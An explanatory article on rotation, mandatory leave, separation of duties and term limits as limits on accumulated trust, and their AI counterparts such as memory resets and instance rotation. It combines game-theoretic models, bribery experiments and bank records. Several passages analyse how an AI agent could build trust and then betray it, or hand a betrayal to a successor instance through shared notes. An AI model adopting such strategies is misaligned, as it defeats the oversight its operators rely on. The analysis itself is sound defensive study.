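# Rotation, term limits and memory resets as limits on accumulated trust

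## What accumulated trust is and how institutions limit it

Accumulated trust is the access, discretion and freedom from checking that a person, or a machine acting for people, gains as its record of good conduct grows. Organisations depend on it because nobody can check everyone's work all the time. But the people who are no longer checked tend to be the ones best placed to do damage. Institutions have long contained this risk by moving staff between posts, making them take leave, dividing sensitive tasks between several people and limiting how long anyone may hold an office. Operators of AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps) can similarly replace a running copy of an agent, clear its memory, let its permissions lapse or split a task between several agents.

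In a bank clerk's first year, for example, a supervisor counts the cash drawer every evening and compares the ledger with the vouchers. The drawer is never short, so after a few years the supervisor counts once a week, then once a quarter, and after ten years not at all. By then the clerk has keys to the vault, signs for larger sums and trains the newcomers, who take their questions to the clerk first. The bank never decided to stop checking, and each relaxation was reasonable given the record so far. But the clerk knows better than anyone that a theft the supervisor would have caught in the first year could now go unnoticed.

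A bank's trust in an employee can keep growing while he steals from it. John Schardt became teller of the Mechanics' Savings Bank & Trust Company in Nashville, Tennessee, in 1888. According to the US Supreme Court, which heard a suit that followed the bank's collapse, he began to embezzle in 1890, and the bank elected him cashier in January 1893, while the thefts were still under way. He died that April, having taken more than $100,000 from a bank with a capital of $50,000. When the bank discovered the loss, it also learned that it was insolvent. It had presumably kept trusting him because the part of his conduct that anyone looked at was still clean.

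The bank was relying on his track record, meaning the history of past conduct on which others base their trust. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes between the record and the trust for AI agents. It defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a delegator's belief that the agent will carry out a task as intended. The paper adds that higher trust lets the delegator spend less on monitoring. But once the clerk's supervisor stops checking, another year without a discovered theft goes into the record whether or not the clerk stole anything, so the record gets longer without getting much more informative.

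The clerk's stake has also grown. Stake is the value that a trusted party could take or destroy at a given moment. In the first year it was one day's drawer, and in the eleventh it is the contents of the vault. Ten years of honesty with a $500 drawer is good evidence that the clerk can be trusted with $500, but weaker evidence that the clerk can be trusted with a vault. Tomašev and colleagues raise the related problem that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

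Fraud surveys suggest that losses rise with the perpetrator's length of service. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), for which the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collected cases from people who had investigated them, puts the median loss at $50,000 when the perpetrator had worked for the organisation for less than a year, $100,000 for one to five years, $138,000 for six to ten and $200,000 for more than ten. Perpetrators with more than ten years' service accounted for only 21% of cases, while those with five years or less accounted for 55%. The figures do not show that trust caused the larger losses. Owners and executives stole far more than ordinary employees, with a median of $475,000 compared with $50,000, and if long-serving staff are more often senior, some of the apparent effect of tenure is an effect of rank. The survey also found that 88% of perpetrators had never been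 charged with or convicted of fraud. Most honest employees have not been either, so a clean criminal record does little to distinguish the two groups.

### The four devices

Job rotation moves people between posts or clients on a schedule, regardless of their performance. Aristotle's *The Athenian Constitution* describes an early example in Athens, where the Council of Five Hundred had fifty members from each of ten tribes. Each tribe's members presided in turn for about five weeks, in an order drawn by lot. Rotation removes a person's position. A clerk who moves from the vault to the loan desk keeps a salary and a good reputation, but a successor takes over and opens the ledger that only the clerk had understood.

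Mandatory leave is a required absence during which someone else does the absent person's work. The substitute matters as much as the absence, because leaving the work undone exposes very little. Many frauds need regular new entries to hide the missing money, as BankersOnline's *Vacation Policies & Procedures* explains, and a person who is away cannot easily make them. According to *Must Take Vacation*, a newspaper item from New Haven, Connecticut, bank tellers and clerks there learned that they would have to take an annual vacation and leave the building for lunch. A local teller had just confessed to embezzling and to hiding it by staying at his desk for years without a vacation or a lunch hour.

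Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that no single party can complete it alone. The US Congress wrote it into the act of 2 September 1789 that established the Treasury Department. The Treasurer held the money but could pay it out only on a warrant drawn by the Secretary, countersigned by the Comptroller and recorded by the Register. This denied the Treasurer sole control from the first day in office, and a long, clean record did not change that.

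Divided duties fail when the people who share them work together. Claudius Patten, in *The Methods and Machinery of Practical Banking* (1891), gives an example from a bank examination. The examiner counted the receiving teller's cash, found it correct and handed it back. The next day he checked the loans and the securities that borrowers had pledged against them. Some of the securities were missing, but the teller had lent the loan clerk enough of the already counted cash to cover the gap. Patten, a bank cashier, thought that no arrangement of checks could absolutely prevent a trusted officer from stealing. In the ACFE survey, two or more people took part in 49% of the cases. The median loss was $55,000 for a lone perpetrator, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. Accomplices may help each other get past the controls, or large schemes may need more people; the medians are consistent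 with either explanation.

A term limit bars a person from an office after a fixed time or number of terms. Livy, in *Ab urbe condita* (translated 1912), describes Roman resolutions that forbade anyone to hold the same office again within ten years or to fill two offices in one year, though he is not sure that all the reforms he lists with them passed. Aristotle describes an Athenian scheme with a looser rule, under which nobody could hold an office twice until everyone else had had a turn. A term limit removes incumbency, meaning both the office and any advantage the holder has in keeping it. Its strength is that nobody has to prove anything against an official, and its most obvious drawback is that it removes good officials along with bad ones.

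### Two stocks of trust

The clerk's accumulated trust can be divided into two parts. Other people hold the first, which is what they believe about the clerk and allow the clerk to do. It includes the supervisor's good opinion, the vault keys and the colleagues' habit of signing whatever the clerk gives them. The clerk holds the second, which is what the clerk knows and has arranged: which customers pay late, which accounts nobody reads, and perhaps a false entry that the clerk has to remove before Friday. Much of this knowledge is equally useful for honest and dishonest purposes. A clerk who knows which accounts nobody reads is the right person to check them for errors and could also steal from them most safely.

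The devices affect the two stocks unevenly. A term limit ends the permissions others have given an official but leaves the official's knowledge and friendships intact. Separation of duties only narrows permissions. Rotation removes the permissions that went with the old post and makes local knowledge less useful without erasing it. If a period of leave changes anything, it changes what others believe, because a substitute may come across arrangements that need regular upkeep.

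A two-week vacation does not always expose a fraud, because some frauds can go that long without attention. *Defalcations In The First National Bank Of New York*, a newspaper item, describes a teller who had stolen over several years and covered the shortage while he was away for two weeks. He was in charge of the morning mail, and during an examination he took $690,000 worth of items from it to make up the shortage in the previous day's total, so that the examiner's sum came out right. Other employees give themselves away before any leave begins. In *Cashier Had Good Reason for Staying Home*, another newspaper item, a New York dry goods firm offered its cashier a vacation, and he declined, saying he was fond of work. The firm became suspicious, examined his books and alleged a shortage of more than $15,000.

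No employer can make a clerk forget, so the stock that lies with the clerk remains after evenings and vacations away from work. AI agents differ from people in this respect, and understanding how requires knowing roughly where an agent stores what it knows.

### Where an AI agent keeps what it knows

Most current agents run on a language model, which consists of a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model produces useful text. The weights hold the model's general knowledge, skills and dispositions, including any bad ones that training happened to produce. Ordinary use does not change them. If an agent handles invoices for a year, its weights stay the same unless the developer trains the model further or replaces it.

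An operator runs a model by loading its weights onto computers. Each running copy, with its own context, is an instance. A provider can run thousands of instances of one model at once, all using the same weights. An instance receives no information about what the others are doing unless software passes text between them.

Context is the text available to an instance while it works: its instructions, the user's messages, documents, search results and its own earlier output. The model computes each next piece of text from its weights and the context. Anything an instance learns about a particular job therefore has to be kept in its context, where space is limited. If nobody saves the text when the session ends, that knowledge is lost.

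Persistent memory lets an agent keep information between sessions in notes, files or databases. Suppose an agent learns that a certain supplier always bills in euros and writes this in a file. A week later, a new instance starts without the earlier conversation in its context. Software copies the note into that context, and the new instance handles the supplier correctly. A note that reads "the reviewer never opens attachments" would carry over in the same way.

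The surrounding software usually stores an agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that other computer systems use to recognise it. Deleting the agent's files does not change its users' habits. A person who has approved its last two hundred requests may still approve the next one without reading it.

The clerk analogy is imperfect here. A new clerk starts with no record at the bank, whereas a new AI instance may be two seconds old and already receive the trust that thousands of other instances have earned under the same product name. This is partly fair, since they all share the same weights. But the other instances worked with different contexts and perhaps different notes, so their good conduct may not predict how an instance will behave when it has just read something misleading in its memory.

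### The devices and their AI counterparts

A memory reset clears an agent's context, its persistent memory or both. Instance rotation transfers a task to a fresh instance of the same model or a different one. Memory resets, instance rotation, expiring permissions and the division of duties between agents are rough counterparts to the four human devices.

| Human device | What it clears, and what the person keeps | AI counterpart | What the counterpart clears | What survives |
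|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job rotation | Clears the position; the person keeps skills, memories and general reputation | Instance rotation | The old instance's context | Weights, if the model stays the same; files and credentials, if they belong to the task; users' habits |
| Mandatory leave | Interrupts concealment; the person keeps all knowledge and returns to the post | Memory reset | Context, persistent memory or both | Weights; work files outside the memory; credentials; users' habits |
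| Separation of duties | Clears sole control; the person keeps the post and all knowledge | Division of a task between agents with different permissions | Each agent's ability to finish the task alone | Weights, which agents of one model share; files; narrower credentials; users' habits |
| Term limit | Clears incumbency; the person keeps knowledge, allies and a name | Permissions that expire | Credentials, once the fixed time is over | Weights; files; users' habits, including the habit of renewing permissions unread |

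Leave and memory resets are the least alike of the four pairs. A clerk on leave still remembers everything while someone else does the clerk's work, whereas a reset erases the agent's memory and brings in no one else. If an agent had left itself a damaging note, the reset would destroy that evidence unless someone read the memory first. Pausing the agent for a week while another agent or a human works from its files would be closer to leave. Expiring permissions are more like their human counterpart, although the periods are much shorter. Tomašev and colleagues propose that in high-stakes settings such as health care, an agent should get access only for the duration of the task.

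For each of these devices, we need evidence on whether it reduces harm and what useful knowledge it destroys. Ancient governments seem to have worried about losing useful knowledge. According to *Restrictions on the Election of Consuls and Censors*, a passage in Theodor Mommsen's history of Rome, the Romans suspended the ten-year interval between consulships in 217 BC for as long as the war in Italy lasted, and allowed no exemption from it afterwards. Athens barred most repeat terms in civil office but let its citizens hold military commands any number of times. Both exceptions make sense if experience was most valuable in war.

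Long service does not always build knowledge, however. Patten had watched bank officers spend years in one subordinate post and become worse at even their familiar routine work than newcomers of no greater ability, a decline he called rust. If he was right, a bank loses less by moving such people than their years of service would suggest. Patten himself did not recommend moving them, and trusted instead in "sturdy resolution" and good mental habits.

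## Formal models of building trust and betraying it

A clerk who means to steal has to decide when. Stealing in the first week yields little and ends the job, while waiting brings wages, more trust and more money to steal. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, offers several models of this decision, which can be used to work out what a term limit or a rotation would change. Most of the models assume a self-interested party that plans ahead, which fits an embezzler well but may not fit an AI agent.

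### An adviser with hidden motives

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied how a person decides whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. In the simplest case, an adviser is either a friend, who shares the listener's interests, or an enemy, who gains what the listener loses. An enemy can promise loyalty as easily as a friend can, so the listener learns only from what the adviser does. The adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information.

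An enemy can also build trust by telling the truth. Suppose the listener faces one decision in each period, some more important than others, and finds out afterwards whether the advice was true. A lie gains the enemy an amount proportional to the decision's importance but ends the relationship. Telling the truth gains the enemy nothing today but preserves the chance to lie later. If today's decision is worth 1 and a decision worth 20 is coming soon, the enemy does better to tell the truth now and lie when the larger decision arrives, if nothing comparable follows it. The same reasoning explains why long relationships can work without binding contracts and when an adviser gains by exploiting a reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who model how an actor manages and exploits a source of secret intelligence, write that in such models the actor usually builds trust early and exploits it later.

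A good record should raise the listener's trust only to the extent that an enemy would have been less likely to produce it. If the listener starts out 80% confident that the adviser is a friend, friends always tell the truth, and an enemy would tell the truth half the time, one true report raises that confidence to 89% and five raise it to 99%. But if an enemy would always tell the truth about small decisions, no number of true reports about them raises the confidence above 80%, because a friend and an enemy would produce the same record.

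Concern for reputation can also spoil advice from someone who shares the decision maker's preferences. In *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001), such an adviser fears looking biased. When the truth supports the conclusion that a biased adviser would also push, the honest adviser has a reason to lie, and if the concern is strong enough, the advice conveys no information. The adviser cares about looking unbiased only because it preserves influence over later decisions. On the last day there are no later decisions, so an honest adviser can speak plainly, which means the end of a term does not make everyone behave worse.

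Institutions often deal with uncertain motives by starting small. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) derives this policy from a model in which an adviser knows the facts, a receiver makes the decisions, and only the receiver knows whether she is biased. If she makes a biased decision, she reveals her bias and gets no more useful information. The two divide a fixed total of importance among a fixed number of periods. If the possible bias is large and the receiver's initial reputation is poor, both prefer to start with small decisions and end with large ones, because a biased receiver will refrain from acting on her bias only if later decisions matter enough. The larger the possible bias, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow. This arrangement also puts the largest stake in the final period, when a biased receiver no longer has any reason to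 hold back.

### A good name as something to keep and something to spend

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models markets in which AI agents sell services and handle other people's money. One of its examples is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain that gives each agent a public identity and a feedback record without necessarily linking either to a verified person. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe an agent's reputation. F is how good its ratings are, and M is how much evidence supports them. Together they determine v, the volume of business clients entrust to the agent, which serves as its stake. The volume rises with both numbers, and good ratings attract more business when more evidence supports them.

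In each period the agent either serves its clients honestly or takes what it can and starts again from a damaged or new identity. Writing d for a deposit and k for the cost of starting again, betrayal pays more than honesty in the current period if

(θ − d)v − k > fv − adv − c

On the left, θ is the share of the entrusted volume that the agent can take, d is the deposit it forfeits if it cheats, also as a share of the volume, and k is a fixed cost. On the right, f is the agent's fee per unit of volume, a is its cost of tying up each unit of deposit, and c is the cost of the effort it puts into good service.

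With no deposit, re-entry cost or effort cost, the condition reduces to θ > f. In their numerical baseline, Gatta and colleagues let the agent either take 70% of the volume or earn a 6% fee, so an agent that cared only about the present would nearly always cheat. With their re-entry cost of 0.05 and maximum volume of 1, and ignoring effort, a deposit of about 60% of the volume would be needed to remove the temptation at every level of reputation. They call this comparison myopic and use it only as a benchmark because it ignores the business that a cheat gives up.

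When future business is counted, a better reputation can make betrayal more or less tempting, because it gives the agent both more to lose and more to take. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the agent's discount factor, the value today of one unit that arrives next period. When reputation changes slowly and there is no deposit, a better reputation makes betrayal more tempting if θ(1 − δ) > f and less tempting if θ(1 − δ) < f. With the baseline numbers and a discount factor of 0.9, the left side is 0.07 and the fee is 0.06, so temptation grows with reputation. At 0.95, the left side drops to 0.035 and temptation shrinks as reputation grows, so a small difference in patience can decide whether a growing reputation makes the agent safer or more dangerous. Gatta and colleagues found no such clean division when ratings respond quickly to recent service. Temptation could then rise with reputation over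 part of the range and fall over another.

They also compared letting an agent keep its name after a betrayal, with lower ratings, with making it start again under a new name with almost no record. When the agent had to start again, betrayal was generally worthwhile at fewer levels of reputation, because the agent kept less of the old name's value. An agent that stays honest can still become lazy. In the model, better ratings never raise its best level of effort, since it has less left to gain from trying harder, although a longer record tends to raise it.

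### A known last day

A simpler version of the model lets us compare terms of office by hand. Suppose an agent earns f = 0.1 of its stake in each honest period. It can take θ = 0.8 of the stake by betrayal, but it earns nothing afterwards. Its discount factor is δ = 0.9 and its stake stays at 1. Staying honest forever is worth 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. Betraying now is worth 0.8, so the agent stays honest. In general, delaying betrayal is at least as good as betraying now if f ≥ (1 − δ)θ, which here means 0.1 ≥ 0.08.

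Now the employer announces that the agent will leave after ten periods. In the tenth period, the agent gets 0.1 by staying honest and 0.8 by stealing, so it steals. In the ninth, it can steal for 0.8, or earn 0.1 and steal one period later, which is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, so it waits. The advantage of waiting is slightly larger in each earlier period, so the agent is honest for nine periods and steals in the tenth. This is the end-of-term effect, in which agents behave worse when they can expect no further reward for behaving well. In this example the term limit causes the theft, because the agent would have stayed honest without one.

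An employer who foresaw this would entrust nothing to the agent in the tenth period. The ninth would then become the last period worth stealing in, so the employer would have to protect that one too, and so on back to the start. Rasmusen (2006), a game theory textbook, applies this kind of reasoning to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If both know which round is the last, they betray each other in it. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so cooperation unravels back to the first round. *Le Bureau des Légendes*, a paper on people coerced into serving two rival intelligence agencies, lists "terminal unraveling" among the reasons why a double agent's position must eventually collapse.

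Real employers mostly keep trusting people until their last week. Uncertainty about motives, as in Sobel's model, helps explain why. If most employees are friends, employers lose more by refusing to trust anyone near the end than they do from the occasional theft. Researchers have studied the size of the end-of-term effect in mayors serving their final permitted term.

The employer could instead keep the date secret. Suppose it removes the agent with probability r at the end of each period, without giving it a chance to steal first. The agent then receives next period's earnings only if it still holds the post, so δ becomes δ(1 − r). With the numbers above, the agent betrays at once if r exceeds about 2.8%, because waiting is no longer worthwhile.

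With a removal rate of 2.8% per period, the agent can expect to stay about 36 periods, yet it steals immediately. When it knows it has exactly ten periods, it waits until the tenth. It can wait because the announced date guarantees one last chance to steal, whereas under random removal it risks losing that chance each period it waits.

### Ten periods or forty

If the stake is constant, the employer gains nothing from theft happening earlier. But trust usually grows, and a thief who acts early then takes less. Suppose the stake starts at 1 and grows by 1 each period. An agent with a known term of 40 periods always gains by waiting, and takes 0.8 × 40 = 32 at the end. Four agents who serve ten periods each, each starting from a stake of 1, take 8 apiece, also 32 in total. The shorter term reduces the largest single loss by three quarters but leaves the total loss unchanged.

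That equality depends on steady growth. The next table gives the total theft over 40 periods for other growth patterns, still assuming that each agent steals on its last day.

| Stake after t periods in the post | One holder for 40 periods | Four holders for 10 periods each |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Square root of t | 5.1 | 10.1 |
| t | 32 | 32 |
| t squared | 1,280 | 320 |

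A term limit lowers the employer's total loss only when the stake grows more than proportionally with time served. If newcomers get nearly full access within days, replacing people often creates more last days on which someone can betray the employer. Term limits also reduce the work done. With steady growth, one agent serving 40 periods handles 820 units, while four agents serving 10 periods each handle 220 in total. The employer loses 32 in both cases, but the four agents do only about a quarter as much business.

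The size of the largest loss can still matter more than the total. One employee's thefts ruined the Nashville bank. Suppose that one candidate in ten is dishonest and that the employer can survive any total loss up to 20. A single long-serving agent then brings a 10% chance of ruin. With four agents serving short terms, the chance of at least one theft rises to 34%, but the employer is ruined only if three or more of them steal, which has a probability of about 0.4%. The expected loss is 3.2 either way. The calculation assumes that each agent's honesty is independent of the others', which would be wrong for four copies of one AI model.

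Handovers can also lower the total loss if successors discover earlier thefts. Suppose each successor has a one-half chance of discovering the previous agent's theft, after which the employer guards the stake properly for the rest of the 40 periods. The first theft still costs 8, but the second, third and fourth happen with probabilities of one half, one quarter and one eighth, so the expected total is 15. A single long-serving agent takes the full 32 before any successor arrives to discover the theft.

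Random removal also looks better when stakes grow. If the employer removes agents with probability 10% per period, an agent that survives long enough steals in its thirteenth period, but only 28% get that far. Over the long run the employer loses about 0.39 per period, compared with 0.8 under fixed ten-period terms. The largest single theft rises from 8 to 10.4, because some agents stay longer than ten periods. The gain depends on locking the agent out without notice, since an agent that kept its access for one more day would know that day was its last and could steal then. These figures leave out the useful knowledge lost in each handover, which an employer would also have to weigh when choosing how often to replace an agent.

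### When replacement keeps people careful

Replacement affects an agent's incentives by changing how long the agent expects to stay in the role. It also changes what everyone else believes, which can strengthen the agent's incentive to behave well.

Reputation is a weaker check on a firm when customers see only noisy results. Suppose a competent firm that tries hard satisfies nine customers in ten and an inept firm satisfies five in ten. Customers who are 99.99% sure that a firm is competent will still be 99.95% sure after a failure, because they blame bad luck. The firm can therefore slack off with almost no damage to its reputation at first, but customers eventually notice. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that under such monitoring nobody can permanently keep a reputation for conduct that would not be in their interest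 if everyone knew their true type.

Good conduct can keep its value when firms sometimes change hands without customers noticing, because customers then never trust a firm completely. In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson 2001), firms occasionally leave the market, and competent and inept newcomers compete to inherit their reputations. Competent owners then choose high effort to set themselves apart from inept ones. If the firm in the example has a 5% chance of a new owner in every period, and half of all new owners are inept, customers can never be more than 97.5% sure that the owner is competent. One failure from that level cuts their confidence to about 89%.

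Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, obtained a more general result for a long-lived player who meets a series of short-lived ones and may be replaced at random without anyone seeing it. They calculated the least that the long-lived player can expect to earn, both at the start and after any possible history. As the player becomes very patient and replacement becomes very rare, at suitable relative speeds, both minimums approach what the player could earn by publicly committing in advance to the best course of conduct. A player with a bad past can recover because others allow for the possibility that the offender has been replaced.

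Replacement gives the current holder less future to protect, but it also keeps observers attentive. Ekmekci and colleagues get their result when replacement is rare compared with the player's patience. This is consistent with the worked example, where a removal rate of only 3% was already too high and led to immediate betrayal.

Scheduled rotation is also visible to everyone, unlike the replacements in these models. Colleagues know when a clerk is new and can decide afresh how much to check. An AI provider that changes the model behind an unchanged product name is closer to the theory's unseen replacement. Customers who know that such changes happen have reason to keep checking.

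### Short records and new names

The worked example assumed that a betrayal ends the agent's career. If clients can instead see only the most recent periods of its record, an agent that steals gets no work until the theft drops out of view, and then starts again with a clean history. With the numbers used above and a constant stake of 1, stealing and waiting pays better than honesty if clients see 14 periods back or fewer, and honesty pays better if they see 15 or more. A short record therefore encourages a cycle in which the agent builds trust, steals, waits, and then builds trust again with clients who don't know about the theft.

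A new name has the same effect without the wait. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who made up an illness and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group for eating disorders. After the members found her out, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and when that group banished her too, she joined another. In the worked example, an agent that could get a free new name and the full stake back at once would steal in every period, earning 0.8 each time instead of 0.1. Only a re-entry cost of at least 0.7 of the stake would keep it honest. This is the one-period condition of Gatta and colleagues with no deposit and no cost of effort.

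Friedman and Resnick modeled how easily changed names harm honest people. In their model, members of a large population play a prisoner's dilemma with a randomly chosen partner in each period. Two players who cooperate get 1 each and two who defect get nothing, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. At the end of each period a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. If nobody can change names, everyone can cooperate, because players defect against anyone who misbehaved in the previous period. If players can change names freely, an offender comes back as a newcomer.

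Society can still discourage players from cheating and then changing their names by treating newcomers badly. Friedman and Resnick call the practice paying your dues: a newcomer cooperates with an established player, who may defect in return. Cheating stops being worthwhile because a cheat who takes a new name has to go through this again. The average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each period. The loss is about 5% when the average player stays for ten periods and about 11% when the average is five, so distrust of newcomers lowers payoffs more where turnover is higher. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does substantially better in a large population that includes a few malicious players or occasional mistakes. They suggest that an eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's check to clear but ship to an established buyer immediately.

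"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" considers two ways to spare honest newcomers from distrust. One is an entry fee that makes new names expensive, but a fee high enough to deter rich offenders also shuts out poor honest people. The other is an intermediary that gives each person a single pseudonym for each setting, using cryptography so that it cannot tell which pseudonym belongs to whom. People who accept such a pseudonym commit to keeping their record, and cooperation in the model returns to nearly its full level.

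The important question for rotation and resets is who controls the record. When a bank moves a clerk, it keeps the personnel file, so the clerk doesn't start the next job with a clean slate. Similarly, an operator can clear an AI agent's memory while keeping logs of what the agent did. But if the reset also deletes those logs, or gives the agent a new identifier that nobody can connect to the old one, it works as an amnesty. An agent that could trigger its own reset would be in the same position as the woman in the support groups.

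### Agents that do not plan ahead

These models describe players who weigh a gain today against later gains: Sobel's enemy, the agent of Gatta and colleagues, the thief in the worked example, the competent firms in Mailath and Samuelson's market, and the long-lived player of Ekmekci and colleagues. Friedman and Resnick's ordinary players also plan, although the model allows for people who do harm for its own sake or by accident. An AI agent may have no aim beyond its current task, and its operator may not know whether it has one. But the human behind it may still plan. Gatta and colleagues are concerned with whoever controls an agent and can abandon it after exploiting the trust it has built, and the incentives apply to that person however simple the software is.

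Suppose the agent makes mistakes but never plans a betrayal. In each period it has a 1% chance of an error that destroys 0.8 of the stake, after which it continues working. If the stake grows by 1 per period, the expected loss over 40 periods is about 6.6 with one agent and 1.8 with four agents serving ten periods each. With a planner, the total was 32 in both cases. But the four short terms also handle only about a quarter of the business, so the loss per unit of work is the same. Because this agent doesn't time its errors, the employer can set and announce an end date without prompting a betrayal.

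An AI agent that does plan might not regard a reset as the end. The worked example assumes that the agent values only its own earnings, so every reset creates a last day. An agent whose goal concerned the outside world, or the success of other instances of the same model, would lose little when a fresh instance took over. It could leave the betrayal to its successor, if the successor had the same goal and could find out how far the plan had progressed. Clearing the notes passed between them might then disrupt the plan, but shortening each instance's term would not by itself give either of them a reason to betray sooner.

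Sobel's lesson about clean records also applies to agents that don't plan. Suppose an agent handles invoices correctly up to $10,000 but, because of some quirk in its training, mishandles larger ones. Its record on small invoices is perfect, so its employer gives it larger ones. The agent has no motive to steal and was not waiting for an opportunity, yet its history looks exactly like that of a patient thief. A trial with large invoices and no real money could reveal the fault, but more small invoices would not.

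## Job rotation in laboratory experiments and company records

In most of the models above, one agent can betray the people who trust it. Bribery also requires the briber and the official to trust each other. A firm that pays an official for a permit cannot sue if the permit never comes. If the two expect to deal with each other for years, they hardly need a court, because whoever cheats loses future deals. Rotation might therefore reduce corruption by cutting these relationships short, which gives each side less reason to keep its promises.

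In June 1998 the German federal government issued a directive to rotate staff in posts prone to corruption. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, explained why it would be hard to tell from real agencies whether this worked. Bribery is secret, so nobody can measure it well before or after the change. Agencies also tend to act just after a scandal, when their staff are being careful anyway. Abbink therefore tested rotation in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. The study appeared in a journal as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004).

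### A bribery game with changing partners

One player in each pair is a firm and the other a public official. The firm can offer the official a bribe of 1 to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, and pays a fee of 2 talers for making an offer. If the official accepts, the experimenter triples the bribe, and there is a 0.3% chance of discovery, in which case both players lose all their earnings and have to stop playing. Finally, the official chooses between an honest decision, which pays each of the two 36 talers, and a harmful one, which pays the firm 56 and the official 30 but takes 3 talers from each of the other 16 people in the session. The instructions used neutral words and never mentioned bribery.

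If a firm pays a bribe of 6 talers and the official returns the favour, both end the round with 48. That is 12 more than each would get from honest dealing, while the other players lose 48 between them. The official can instead keep the bribe and decide honestly, which gives the official 54 and leaves the firm with 28. In a fixed pair, the official gains 6 talers now by doing this but may lose 12 in every later round. Changing partners each round removes the risk of those later losses.

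Abbink had 54 people, mostly students, play 30 rounds with a randomly chosen partner in each, and compared them with 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment with the same payoffs. Players bribed each other, although in theory nobody should offer a bribe in either case. Players have no reason to cooperate in the known last round, which should remove the reason to cooperate in each earlier round.

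| Average over 30 rounds | Fixed pairs | New pairs each round |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe offered, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Share of decisions that were harmful | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Earnings per player per round, in talers | 29.59 | 32.22 |

With rotation, harmful decisions fell by two thirds and bribes fell by 44%. Firms offered less, and officials did less in return for the bribes they received. But rotated officials turned down bribes of a given size about as often as officials in fixed pairs. The end-of-term effect worked against the firms here, since officials who had no future with a firm were tempted to keep its bribe and do nothing in return.

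The samples were small. People in the changing pairs influenced one another, so Abbink had only nine independent groups of six. He also did not assign people at random to fixed or changing pairs, since the fixed pairs had played in earlier sessions. Still, the difference in harmful decisions is so large that neither weakness seems likely to explain it.

Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, ran bribery experiments in both countries. Chinese and German officials were less likely to return the favour when they faced strangers, and more likely to exploit the briber. German firms seem to have expected this, since they offered fewer and smaller bribes. Rotation had no significant effect on bribe-giving by Chinese firms. Abbink's result for officials therefore held in both countries, but the result for firms depended on what bribers expected of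 a stranger.

*Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) tested rotation among officials who could not take a bribe without committing themselves to returning the favour. About as many firms offered bribes with rotation as without it, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions. In Abbink's experiment, by contrast, rotation reduced offers but not acceptance, probably because his officials could keep a bribe and still decide honestly. Fisar and colleagues found the firms' persistence consistent with a quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players choose better options more often than worse ones but still make mistakes. An agency that judged rotation by the number of attempted bribes would have missed the reduction in harm.

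These games all omit much of what happens when a real agency rotates its staff. A new official usually stays for years, so rotation breaks up one lasting pair and starts another. Firms can ask around about the newcomer, while Abbink's players could not recognise someone they had met before. His officials also needed no knowledge of their work and were as good at it in the first round as in the last. Abbink noted that a real agency would have to pay to train rotated officials, who would be unfamiliar with current cases, and might need better educated staff. Officials in the games also inherit no files from their predecessors, so they cannot discover anything about what their predecessors did.

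### Loan officers who expect a successor

Bank records show the effects of rotation when the new employee inherits the previous one's files. A loan officer who recommended a loan has a reason to keep quiet on learning that the borrower is in trouble. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied this problem in the small and medium business division of a large multinational bank in Argentina. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and also rated its prospects every month, from 1 for the safest to 5 for the worst. Ratings of 4 and 5 were compulsory for firms in default or foreclosure, so officers had discretion only over ratings 1 to 3.

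The bank recommended that no officer handle the same client for more than three years. It did not always follow this recommendation, but 58% of the relationships that reached 34 months ended within the next three months. The timing depended on when the relationship had begun, not on how the borrower was doing, so Hertzberg and colleagues could compare what officers reported when a handover was far off with what they reported when it was close.

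Hertzberg and colleagues studied records covering 1,248 firms and 100 officers from December 1997 to December 2004, although their main comparisons stop at the end of 2001. Until then, a public credit registry showed how other banks rated the same firms in the same month. The researchers could use those ratings to separate a change in the officer's reporting from a change in the firm's health that every bank could see.

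At the end of an officer's first year with a client, firms rated 2 were 20 percentage points more likely to default within a year than firms rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the second year the gap had vanished, so the officer's choice between a 1 and a 2 gave the bank no information beyond what it could have learned from its competitors. At the end of the third year, with a successor about to take over, the gap was 28 points, because officers had corrected the good ratings they had been giving weak firms.

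Two checks make this pattern hard to explain in other ways. The bank also had a computer rating, calculated from financial statements, collateral and repayment history without the officer's judgment. It was no better at predicting default near the three-year mark than before, so the firms had not become easier to assess. The bank also left some officers in place after three years. They had corrected their ratings in the same way as those who moved, so the prospect of a successor was enough to change their reports.

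The bank used the better information, and its lending became more sensitive to the ratings as the handover approached. It also lent more on average, presumably because it could now tell which borrowers were sound. Hertzberg and colleagues estimate that the firms' total borrowing from all banks rose by about 11% in the year before the expected handover.

### Why an officer confesses first

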